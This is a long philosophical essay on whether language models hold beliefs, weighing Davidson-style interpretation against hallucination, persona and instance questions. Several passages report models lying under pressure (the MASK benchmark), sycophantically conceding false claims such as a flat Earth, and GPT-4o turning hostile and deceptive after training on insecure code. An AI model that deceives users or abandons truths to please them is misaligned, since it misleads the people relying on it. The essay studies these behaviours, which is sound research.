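| Pal and colleagues | Stated confidence and bets, searches or concessions | Frequent mismatches |
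| Chen and colleagues | Revised probabilities and Bayes' rule | Some methods come close, others do not |

A model can do well on the first comparison and badly on the last. Smolin and Wilder require one number to predict a model's answers about a single patient, but do not check whether the numbers for smokers and non-smokers average out correctly. They also estimate each threshold from the model's own behaviour, so a model that consistently acts at 40 percent when told to act at 20 percent can still be highly predictable.

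Part of the remaining disagreement may come from asking in separate conversations. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) finds that the probabilities a model gives in separate conversations often break the rules of probability, for instance by not adding up to 1, but that stronger models' probabilities are mostly coherent within a single conversation. This fits the finding that answers depend on the reasoning before them.

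Pal and colleagues found strong models betting against their own estimates, while Smolin and Wilder found that the best models' bets followed their estimates. Smolin and Wilder's best models are newer, and their weaker ones behave more like those that Pal and colleagues tested. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) also found that larger and more capable models revise their probabilities more consistently. But ability can't fully explain the difference, since Pal and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was sometimes less consistent than much smaller models. Running Pal and colleagues' bets on Smolin and Wilder's newer models would show how much of the difference remains.

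For the strongest models and for decisions like these, the coherence principle supports attributing degrees of belief, provided the interpreter looks for the ones that best fit the model's decisions. An interpreter who required exact adherence to the rules of probability could not attribute degrees of belief to any of these models, or to most people.

### A belief that is coherent and false

Smolin and Wilder's main test checks whether a model's answers fit together, regardless of whether they are true. Suppose Jamie, a player in a Werewolf game, is an innocent villager. A model puts the probability that Jamie is a werewolf at 0.9, votes to eliminate Jamie, accepts every bet that Jamie is a werewolf and calls it "very likely". The model's sixteen answers fit together perfectly, so an interpreter who follows the coherence principle should conclude that the model falsely believes Jamie is a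 werewolf.

The agreement principle allows this false belief too, because the model is right about much else, such as who is still alive and who has spoken. Under the humanity principle, the interpreter has to look for a reason for the belief. If Jamie has dodged every question, we would probably have suspected Jamie too. If another player has a similar name, the model could have confused the two. Without such an explanation, an interpreter who follows Grandy would reconsider whether the model means the same thing by "werewolf" as we do.

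The principles lead to more sharply different interpretations if the error is systematic. A model might treat the healthiest patients as the sickest in its probabilities, decisions and bets, and be just as predictable as an accurate model. An interpreter looking for agreement would suspect that the model uses "has kidney disease" to mean "has healthy kidneys", since most of its answers would then be true. An interpreter who asks only for coherence could accept either that reading or the one on which the model is wrong about the patients, as she could with the man who had swapped "Sydney" and "Canberra".

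### When it makes sense to give in

It can be reasonable to drop a correct answer when someone objects. Suppose, for illustration, that users object to 10 percent of right answers and 60 percent of wrong ones. If a model has a credence of 0.6 in its answer, an objection should lower it to 0.06/(0.06 + 0.24), or 0.2, so changing the answer is sensible. If its credence is 0.99, an objection should lower it only to about 0.94.

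When the same user objects a second time without a new argument, the objection is hardly new evidence. If the model treated every objection as if it came from a new person, three objections would lower its credence in its answer from 0.99 to 0.94, then 0.73, then 0.31.

In their third experiment, Pal and colleagues told models that their answers were incorrect and recorded which ones they changed. In general, the models were moderately more likely to change answers in which they had less confidence, but they also changed some high-confidence answers and kept some low-confidence ones. GPT-4o and its smaller version were the most consistent, while the Gemini models did no better than the small open models.

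A low-confidence answer that the model immediately drops was probably a guess. Cases where the model has good reason to be sure are harder to interpret.

### Persuading a model that the Earth is flat

Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, told models that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, that the Moon landings were fake, that evolution is false, that the Earth is flat and that 2 + 2 = 5. The models began by rejecting each claim. The researchers then argued with them for 20 turns, using a different tactic in each turn but offering no evidence for the claims. They repeated every conversation five times.

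Some tactics were personal, such as getting a model to agree that it and the researcher were friends and that friends trust each other, then arguing that it should accept that Barcelona is the capital. Others were philosophical, such as getting a model to admit that its convictions were only statistical products of its training, then arguing that it couldn't be sure about the Moon landings.

The researchers counted a model as giving in if it endorsed the false claim or openly suspended judgement, but not if it admitted some uncertainty while still affirming the truth. All eight models available in October 2025 gave in on every claim, typically after three to eight turns. Some of the eight successors tested in February 2026 resisted the personal appeals that had worked before, but they could still be made to give in by raising doubts about how they know anything. They first conceded that their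 confidence was "merely distributional weight", then applied the concession to ordinary facts, and finally gave up the fact in dispute.

Sokol and colleagues recorded a model as giving in at a turn if it did so in at least one of the five conversations, so their results show that models can give in, but not how often they do. They also grouped together endorsement and suspended judgement, which are very different evidence of belief. GPT-4o, for example, called it "reasonable" to accept that the Moon landings were fake, but did not say that they were.

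Sokol and colleagues argue that a core belief, one that many others depend on, should survive a challenge that offers no evidence against it. Most of us would go on believing that 2 + 2 = 4 even if we couldn't answer a clever sceptic. At the point of giving in, a model could have admitted that it had no reply and kept the belief, but none did. However, the researchers did not put people through the same conversations, and they acknowledge that a model might be accommodating the user or pretending without saying so.

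### Asking with and without pressure

To tell whether a model has changed its mind or is only saying what the situation calls for, we need to know what it says when it isn't under pressure. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's answers with and without pressure. It has 1,500 examples, each with a claim that the researchers know to be true or false and a prompt that gives the model a reason to say otherwise. The prompt might ask the model to defend an organization whose position depends on a false statistic, or to continue a draft that already contains a false claim.

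They then ask about the same claim neutrally three times, adding two indirect questions if the claim is simply true or false. Answers that agree count as the model's belief, and contradicting that belief under pressure counts as a lie. A model that has no consistent belief, or that avoids the question under pressure, does not count as lying.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models, and none was clearly honest in more than 46 percent of the examples. Claude 3.7 Sonnet contradicted its belief in 26.6 percent and Grok 2 in 63 percent. Developers have since replaced these models, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones. Models trained with more computation knew more of the facts but were not more honest.

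They also avoided prompts that offer new evidence for the false claim, because such evidence might change the model's belief instead of leading the model to contradict it. The same distinction applies to the dropped answer. If a user shows a model a convincing but forged government notice that the capital has moved to Barcelona, and the model changes its answer, its belief may have changed too. A change of belief is much less likely if the user only appeals to friendship.

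These answers aren't necessarily lies, even if the model believes the truth and says something else. Ren and colleagues define a lie partly by the intention to make someone believe it, but they rely on the examples to supply that intention and don't check for it in each answer. A model that writes a press release for a client may be more like a speechwriter than a liar. The misstatement reading fits either way, since it doesn't require an intention to deceive.

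Their method assumes, reasonably, that the neutral answer is the sincere one. Smolin and Wilder point out that tests like this one make sense only if models have beliefs that we can elicit, and they see their own results as support for the view that models do.

### Did the model change its mind?

Suppose a model says that Madrid is the capital of Spain, but agrees that it is Barcelona after the user appeals to their friendship. In every new conversation, it says Madrid again.

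The model has asserted two conflicting sentences, so an interpreter who follows the agreement principle must first decide which one it holds true. She will choose Madrid and treat "Barcelona" as a misstatement. This seems right, but the reason is poor, because she is deciding which answer the model meant by checking which one she agrees with, and the pressure makes no difference. If a model first said that the capital of Australia was Sydney and changed to Canberra when the user objected, the same rule would make the second answer the sincere one.

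Under the humanity principle, pressure can explain a false statement without a false belief. We can easily imagine agreeing with an insistent friend that Barcelona is the capital to keep the peace, but not coming to believe it because the friend wanted us to. This favours the misstatement reading, as does the way developers train models. Sokol and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that models agree with users because human raters preferred agreeable answers, which would explain why a model says "Barcelona" without giving it any reason to believe it.

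This argument is weaker when the pressure is philosophical. People sometimes lose ordinary beliefs while thinking about scepticism and regain them soon afterwards. The philosopher David Hume wrote that his doubts disappeared over dinner and a game of backgammon. A model that suspends judgement about the shape of the Earth after a sceptical argument might have no settled belief about it for the rest of the conversation. That would fit the guess reading better than the misstatement reading.

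Under the coherence principle, the beliefs an interpreter attributes to a model depend on which of its answers she includes. After GPT-4o agreed that the Earth is flat, it explained the horizon as a boundary and the sun as a lamp circling above a vast room. If she considers only this part of the conversation, she can credit the model with the false belief that the Earth is flat, because everything it said there fits. But its answers fit a story or a supposition equally well, and the user had asked the model to trust his judgement over its own. Once she includes the model's other conversations, the best fit is a steady belief in a round Earth and a desire to please the user.

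She shouldn't invent the desire just to make the answers fit. Ren and colleagues offer some independent evidence for attributing desires. They asked models to choose between outcomes such as returning a lost wallet and falsifying a financial report, and the models that valued the honest outcomes more tended to lie less in the main test. The correlation was only moderate, but we would expect it if the false answers came from the models' values rather than their beliefs.

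The interpreter can also test the three readings directly, starting from the point at which the model has agreed to "Barcelona".

| Next step | Misstatement: still believes Madrid | Mistake: now believes Barcelona | Guess: no settled belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask it to book a flight to the seat of Spain's government | Books Madrid | Books Barcelona | Could book either |
| Drop the appeal to friendship and ask whether its last answer was true | Takes it back | Stands by it | Says it is unsure |
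| Look for an internal state that tracks the capital | Still indicates Madrid | Now indicates Barcelona | Indicates neither clearly |

Ren and colleagues tried a version of the second test on GPT-4o. After it answered under pressure, they took it out of its role and asked whether it had told the truth. Its replies matched the researchers' own verdicts of honesty or lying in 83.6 percent of cases. But a model that gives in easily may also readily admit to lying, because the new question is a form of pressure too. The flight booking is better evidence because nobody has told the model which city to choose, though a model that is still playing along might book Barcelona to stay consistent with its earlier answer. Sokol and colleagues suggest the third test as future work, to see whether a model's internal representation of the claim changes at the moment it gives in.

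## The whole record: do frequent errors rule out belief?

A model that says "Barcelona" to please someone may still believe that the capital of Spain is Madrid, if it believes anything. A sceptic can doubt that it does by adding up its errors, including the myths it repeats, the birthdays it invents and the answers it abandons. Davidson held that a creature that seemed wrong about nearly everything would have no beliefs, not even false ones. An interpreter who follows him therefore has to ask how much a model gets wrong overall.

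### Davidson's test applied to language models

The philosopher Jakub Mácha argues in *Language Without Propositions* that current models fail Davidson's test. His argument has four steps:

1. We have no reason to credit a creature with beliefs unless we can interpret it as having beliefs that are, in Davidson's words, "largely consistent and true by our own standards".
2. Language models hallucinate pervasively, and they do so because of how they work.
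3. So we can't interpret their output as expressing a largely consistent and true set of beliefs.
4. So we have strong grounds to doubt that Davidson's method can attribute beliefs to them.

The first step leaves room for some errors, but Mácha's complaint is that models write too many falsehoods to pass the test.

Mácha directs the argument at Chalmers, who recommended using radical interpretation to find out what AI systems believe. He agrees that Lewis's version suits machines, because an interpreter can look inside a network. But he points out that Chalmers left out the principle of charity, and he thinks Chalmers can avoid the conclusion only by playing down hallucination.

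### People make mistakes too

Chalmers had already answered a simpler objection, that AI systems are too unreliable to have beliefs. He replied that people also give many wrong answers, and that it isn't obvious why this should undermine belief entirely. He suggested looking at how stable a model's answers are. Consistently giving the right answer to a question suggests a true belief, and consistently giving the same wrong answer suggests a false one. If the answer changes from one occasion to the next, or with the prompt, the model has no stable belief on that question. Chalmers compared this to what the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls "in-between believing", in which a person has no definite belief, or perhaps has one only in some contexts. An example might be a man who says he has locked the door but keeps going back to check.

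An interpreter should count only stable answers when judging how many of a model's beliefs are true. Suppose a model gives 70 stable right answers, 5 stable wrong ones and 25 wrong ones that change every time. Only 70 percent of its answers are true, but the changing answers don't express beliefs, so 70 of its 75 beliefs, or 93 percent, are true. This helps only if enough stable answers remain. A model with 3 stable right answers and 97 changing ones would have no false beliefs, but three answers are too few to amount to Davidson's massive agreement.

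Mácha rejects the comparison with people for a different reason. People who say something false usually have a system of beliefs that can justify what they say. A liar knows that the statement is false, and someone who makes a mistake has reasoned badly from other things they believe. Mácha argues that a model produces all its output, true or false, by the same statistical process, that no part of this process justifies the output, and that the false answers we notice are only a symptom of this.

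If that is right, even a model that never made a mistake would have no beliefs, and the second step of the original argument is unnecessary. Mácha may be right about what models lack, but he would need a theory of belief on which justification requires a separate internal mechanism, and Davidson's test doesn't supply one. Davidson's interpreter can't look for such a mechanism in a person. She can only ask for reasons, and she can ask a model too. A model that names Canberra as the capital of Australia may give as reasons that parliament sits there and that the government chose the site as a compromise between Sydney and Melbourne.

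Mácha distrusts reasons of this kind and calls the chain of reasoning that many models display "an explanatory fiction produced for the user". Chalmers agrees that models often give false accounts of why they said something. But this text sometimes has an effect, since Smolin and Wilder found that a model's probabilities depend heavily on the reasoning it has just written. People also misreport their reasons, and their true and false statements come from the same brain.

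The two philosophers also disagree about whether we should expect training to produce true beliefs. Chalmers suggests that a system may need generally true beliefs about the world to predict the next word as well as possible. Mácha replies that the most probable word and the true one can differ, for example when most writers repeat a myth. Both points are sound, and together they suggest that a model will be right where its sources are mostly right, though how often that happens has to be measured.

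### How many errors, out of how many questions?

Mácha gives no figure for how pervasive hallucination is. Developers and researchers publish error rates, but they collect them for other purposes. In OpenAI's comparison, o4-mini was right on 24 percent of the questions it answered and the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini on 46 percent, so by these figures both models fail Davidson's test.

But a test is useful for comparing models only if some of them get the questions wrong, so easy questions, such as whether Paris is in France, add little. TruthfulQA went further and dropped many questions because GPT-3 reliably got them right. A doctor tested only on cases that her colleagues had misdiagnosed would also look incompetent. Both of OpenAI's models date from 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to later models. Newer scores on a test of hard questions would still measure only how a model does on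 those questions.

An invented example shows how much the choice of questions matters. Suppose a model is right 95 percent of the time on common questions, such as capitals and famous battles, and 40 percent of the time on obscure ones. If *c* is the share of common questions, its overall accuracy is

0.95*c* + 0.40(1 − *c*).

This is above 0.75 only if *c* is greater than 0.35/0.55, or about 64 percent.

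| Share of common questions | Answers that are true |
|---|---|
| 90% | 89.5% |
| 64% | 75.2% |
| 50% | 67.5% |
| 20% | 51% |
| 5% | 42.8% |

The model is the same in every row. Davidson never said what percentage counts as "largely" true. If more than half is enough, the model passes when at least 19 percent of the questions are common. If he meant 90 percent, at least 91 percent must be common.

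An interpreter therefore needs a reason to prefer one mix of questions. She could use the questions people ask the model, but these change with its users. She could include every question that has an answer, but then obscure ones, such as when each person who ever lived was born, would far outnumber the rest. Most of us would do badly on such a test too, though we would usually say that we didn't know.

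The agreement Davidson relied on is mostly about trivial matters. A model that invents a birthday for Adam Kalai would also agree that people are born only once, that July has 31 days and that Kalai was born after Julius Caesar. Suppose it accepts nine truths like these for every obscure question it answers. Even if it gets only 40 percent of the obscure questions right, 94 percent of the statements it accepts are true. By this count, models come much closer to passing Davidson's test than their scores on obscure questions suggest.

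In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) require a model to be accurate only on questions where we know the answer and, given the model's training text, are confident that it should know the answer too. They compare this to interpreting someone who speaks an unfamiliar language. We would start by assuming that the speaker is right about whether it is raining or there are chairs in the room, but we wouldn't assume that they are right about monetary policy or quantum computing.

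A model can still fail this test, because the interpreter picks the questions by looking at the training text and not at the model's answers. A model trained on thousands of atlases that still put Paris in Spain would fail. Herrmann and Levinstein think accuracy matters because it is worth attributing beliefs to a model only if its true beliefs help explain why it does so well. If it succeeded without keeping track of what is true, the attribution would explain nothing.

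On questions that meet their standard, the second step of Mácha's argument is doubtful, and Chalmers is right that models consistently answer correctly on many subjects. Mácha's description fits much better on obscure questions.

### Who is Marion Starlight?

Mácha's argument also has a problem with its starting point. To call a model's statement false, we must know what it means. But Davidson's test applies to speech as well as belief, so a creature that fails it gives us no reason to think that it is saying anything. If models failed the test, we couldn't count "The capital of Australia is Sydney" as an error, because they wouldn't have claimed anything about Australia.

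Mácha could reply that a sentence can have a meaning without anyone believing it. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) explain how in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* If a page about Shakespeare blows into a faulty photocopier, the copies are still about Shakespeare, because their words come from a page that somebody wrote. A language model also takes its words from people, and it combines them in ways it learned from intelligible text, so it can produce a new sentence that is meaningful but false, such as "Plato was born in 1564". A program that picked words at random might very rarely produce the same sentence, but only by accident, like wind blowing sand into the shape of letters.

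Bibliotechnism, as Lederman and Mahowald call it, is the view that a model is like a library or a printing press and has no beliefs of its own. They defend the view, then raise a difficulty for it. They asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, to choose a historical person, invent an unrelated name for that person, and state true facts without revealing who it was. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the eighteenth century, attacked the French monarchy in a famous pamphlet, joined the Committee of Public Safety during the Terror, and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. Starlight is plausibly Robespierre. But if the model made up the name, nobody had used it for Robespierre before, so the model can't have copied the name's reference from its training text.

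Lederman and Mahowald consider whether the name could get its reference from other people:

- The people who rated the model's answers in training may have helped, but the authors expect that models without this training could invent names almost as well.
- The developers may have intended the model's words to refer to things. But another team could have built the same model only to measure how probable sentences are, and its output would seem just as meaningful.
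- The user may have intended the new name to refer to whoever the text describes. But the same prompt could have come from a random process, with no user behind it.
- Readers may give the name its reference by understanding it. Lederman and Mahowald think this is the best reply, but a theory of this kind may also give meaning to a frog that happens to croak something like "rain" on nights before it rains.

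The simpler explanation is that the model intended the name to refer to Robespierre, which requires it to have intentions, and presumably beliefs and desires as well. Lederman and Mahowald take the example as some evidence that it does, but they have some sympathy with a bibliotechnist who denies that the model's new names are meaningful while accepting that its other words are.

We identify Marion Starlight much as Wilson identified the person Charles meant by "Caesar", by looking for the person of whom most of the statements are true. If most of the model's statements about the French Revolution had been false, nobody could have identified Robespierre. So the example works only on subjects where the model is mostly right, and there the agreement principle already allows that the model has beliefs. The example gives less support for belief on a subject where the model makes everything up.

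### Errors that fit together, and errors we can explain

An interpreter who follows the coherence principle judges a model's statements by how many of them conflict, not by how many are false. Lederman and Mahowald describe a similar standard for interpretationists. On their account, attributing beliefs explains a system's behaviour well if the resulting predictions are accurate, cover a wide range of situations and are easy to work out. Saying that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground doesn't help us predict when it will want to. But we can predict a good deal from a friend's desire for coffee, including that she won't want more after three cups.

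They apply the standard to hallucination with an example about Lu, a professor of French history. If we tell a model about Lu's job, it may then say that Lu teaches, holds office hours and reads French. We could in principle predict this from the network's weights, but it is far easier to suppose that the model believes Lu is a French history professor. If the model then hallucinates that Lu teaches at Harvard, attributing that belief to it is still useful, because it leads us to expect that the model will put Lu's office in Cambridge.

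If the model's further answers about Lu contradicted each other wildly, the belief would no longer help us predict anything, and we should stop attributing it. If this happened on every subject, an interpretationist would conclude that the model had no beliefs at all. So a bad enough record rules out belief under the coherence principle too, but the answers have to be inconsistent and not merely false.

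Two imaginary models show how the coherence and agreement principles differ. The first gives false answers to 60 percent of questions, but those answers are consistent with one another. The second gives true answers to 60 percent and answers the rest at random. Under the coherence principle, the first model has beliefs about everything, while the second has beliefs on only 60 percent of the questions. Davidson would doubt that the first has any beliefs, and the second does better than the first under the agreement principle. Real models are more like the second on obscure facts, and more like the first when someone has planted a false belief in them.

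Mácha thinks models also fail the test of coherence, because their coherence is between words. He argues that to judge whether two beliefs are compatible, a system must represent each as a proposition, something that can be true or false, and he thinks models don't. He defines a proposition as a separate unit that one can find and change on its own, and cites experiments in which correcting one fact in a model disturbed others.

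Mácha's definition fits badly with Davidson, who thought that what a belief is about depends on the other beliefs around it. If so, we shouldn't expect to change one belief and leave the others alone, in people or in models. Mácha could fairly answer that correcting the capital of Namibia shouldn't affect the capital of Russia. But such side effects show only that the models in those experiments stored facts in a tangled way, not that their answers were incoherent overall. In Smolin and Wilder's tests, a single number predicted most of a strong model's answers about a case.

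Under the humanity principle, frequent errors don't rule out belief if we can explain nearly all of them, as we can with the popular myths and the invented birthdays. The birthdays are also guesses, so they don't add to the model's false beliefs.

The record seems to count more heavily against belief if the interpreter requires the model to have a mind like ours. She can easily imagine a well-read person who knows every capital city and has forgotten most birthdays, but would struggle to imagine that person making up birthdays for hours in the same tone they use for the capitals. The model's behavior would still seem strange to her even if most of its answers were right.

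Herrmann and Levinstein considered a standard close to Lewis's, under which a model's beliefs need only be reasonable given its training text. A model could be trained on lies, much as a demon might deceive a person, and would then have reasonable but terrible beliefs. They find this standard tenable but prefer accuracy for models trained on ordinary text. It is hard to say which falsehoods a model should reasonably believe after training on most of the better text on the internet, and a reasonable but false belief does little to explain a model's success. They allow that the weaker standard may suit models trained on specially made text. The model trained on 40,000 false documents about baking is one of these.

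### Beliefs about some subjects only

Davidson's argument allows a model to have beliefs about some subjects even if it is wrong about others. To have a belief about Sydney, it must have many true beliefs about Sydney, but it doesn't need to know when computer scientists were born. An interpreter can therefore credit it with beliefs about geography but not about obscure birthdays, just as we might say that someone has many beliefs about football and none about organic chemistry.

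She has to draw the boundaries by subject, before she sees which answers are wrong. If she could draw them around single questions, she could exclude every error, and any model would pass. The subjects can't be completely separate either. A model that has beliefs about cities also needs to know roughly what a country is and that people live in places.

Attributing beliefs piecemeal is harder if a belief must be a particular kind of state inside the network. Herrmann and Levinstein look for such a state because they doubt that we can find a model's beliefs from its behaviour alone. They set four conditions, including accuracy. An internal state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree, and the better it meets them, the more useful it is to call it a belief.

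**Coherence** means that the state should treat a sentence and its negation as opposites, give the same verdict on two wordings of one fact, and work for combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French". Levinstein and Herrmann had earlier tested a probe that other researchers had trained to tell true statements from false ones. It scored over 80 percent on a set of common facts, but its accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 percent when they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". So the probe had found something that correlated with truth in the original sentences. A state could pass every test of coherence and still track something other than truth, such as what most people in the West believe.

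**Uniformity** requires the model to represent truth in the same way on every subject, so that a probe trained on cities also works for plants. Herrmann and Levinstein report some weak evidence against this, an earlier finding that the pattern separating true from false statements about cities seemed to change when the statements were negative. But Slocum and colleagues' probe, trained on ordinary statements, also responded to most kinds of planted claim, which is evidence for uniformity.

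The model should use the state when it decides what to write. Suppose someone asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If we alter the state so that the model treats "Umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, and it switches to recommending the newspaper, it was probably using that state.

A model that kept track of truth in a different way for each subject would fail the uniformity condition. Herrmann and Levinstein say that it would still have beliefs in some sense, but no single internal representation of belief. They admit that they want uniformity partly for our convenience, because without it we couldn't use a probe to find out what the model believes about a new subject. That is a good reason to hope for uniformity, but it doesn't justify denying that a model without it believes Paris is in France. An interpretationist can drop this condition and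 keep the others as evidence.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Simon Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models have internal representations by the standards of several philosophical theories. But having beliefs and desires also requires stable dispositions to act on them, and they find suggestive but not decisive evidence that models have such dispositions.

### Whose record is it?

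A count of true and false statements depends on whose statements we include. We usually speak of "the model", but the same trained network talks to millions of people at once and may play many characters. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, ask which of the things associated with a language model has beliefs, if any does.

Chalmers rejects the trained model, the obvious candidate for the believer, partly because it behaves so differently in different conversations that no one set of beliefs describes it. The computer that runs the model is no better a candidate, since one conversation may pass through servers in several states and one server may handle many conversations at once. Many philosophers therefore prefer the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs in a single conversation, on whatever hardware.

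Beckmann and Butlin support the virtual instance by replying to the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who argued that only the written transcript and the unchanged weights connect one step of a conversation to the next, and that this is too little for a lasting mind. They point out that the network also stores information about each token as it processes it, and that later steps draw on this store. In one open model, Llama 3 70B, the prediction at the 101st token draws on 64,000 such links. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "grab it", a state representing "rabbit" was active before it wrote the line's first word, and it steered the line towards that ending. If the software switches to a different model mid-conversation, the new model must build its own store from the transcript. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that the conversation then contains two minds, one after the other.

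Another candidate is the persona, a stable character that the network adopts, such as the helpful assistant that developers train it to play. The three candidates give different records:

| Who has the beliefs | Which statements count | What to say about the three birthdays |
|---|---|---|
| The trained model | Everything it writes for anybody | It contradicts itself, so it believes none of them |
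| The virtual instance | What it writes, or would write, in one conversation | Each instance has given only one date, which it may believe or only suppose |
| The persona | What the network writes in that character | The same assistant has given three dates, so it still contradicts itself |

If each conversation is a separate believer, most of the contradictions disappear, because they occur between conversations. The error rate changes much less, because Davidson's interpreter counts what a speaker would say as well as what it has said, and the same network would answer further questions in every conversation. So treating conversations as believers weakens Mácha's complaint about inconsistency more than his complaint about falsehood.

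Treating the persona as the believer can change the error rate as well. Suppose a network gives 800 answers as a helpful assistant, and 90 percent of them are true. It gives another 200 as a conspiracy theorist that users have asked it to play, and 20 percent of those are true. Overall, 760 of the 1,000 answers are true, or 76 percent. The assistant's rate is still 90 percent, because the conspiracy theorist's errors don't count against it.

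In one experiment that Beckmann and Butlin report, researchers found a pattern of activity that marks whether a network treats a claim as true or false, and what it marked as true depended on the persona. If this holds generally, different characters may differ in what they treat as true and not only in what they say. This makes it less certain that a network playing a conspiracy theorist believes the truth all along and is only acting, like someone playing a villain.

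Some characters are too fleeting to count as personas on their definition, which requires stable beliefs and values. But some personas appear without anybody asking for them. When researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 pieces of insecure code, it gave hostile or deceptive answers to half of a set of unrelated questions, while models trained on secure code never did. Other researchers found patterns of activity that correspond to traits such as flattering the user or hallucinating, and could strengthen or weaken a trait by altering its pattern. A tendency to invent facts may therefore belong partly to the character a network is playing, in which case two personas of the same network could have quite different records of accuracy.

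Treating the persona as the believer doesn't solve the problem of the birthdays, because the same helpful assistant gave all three. Beckmann and Butlin therefore take seriously a combined view, on which the believer is a persona within a single conversation. Suppose a user talks an assistant into becoming a flat-earther halfway through a chat. On the virtual instance view, one believer may have changed its mind about the shape of the Earth. On the combined view, the assistant never changed its mind but was replaced by a second believer.
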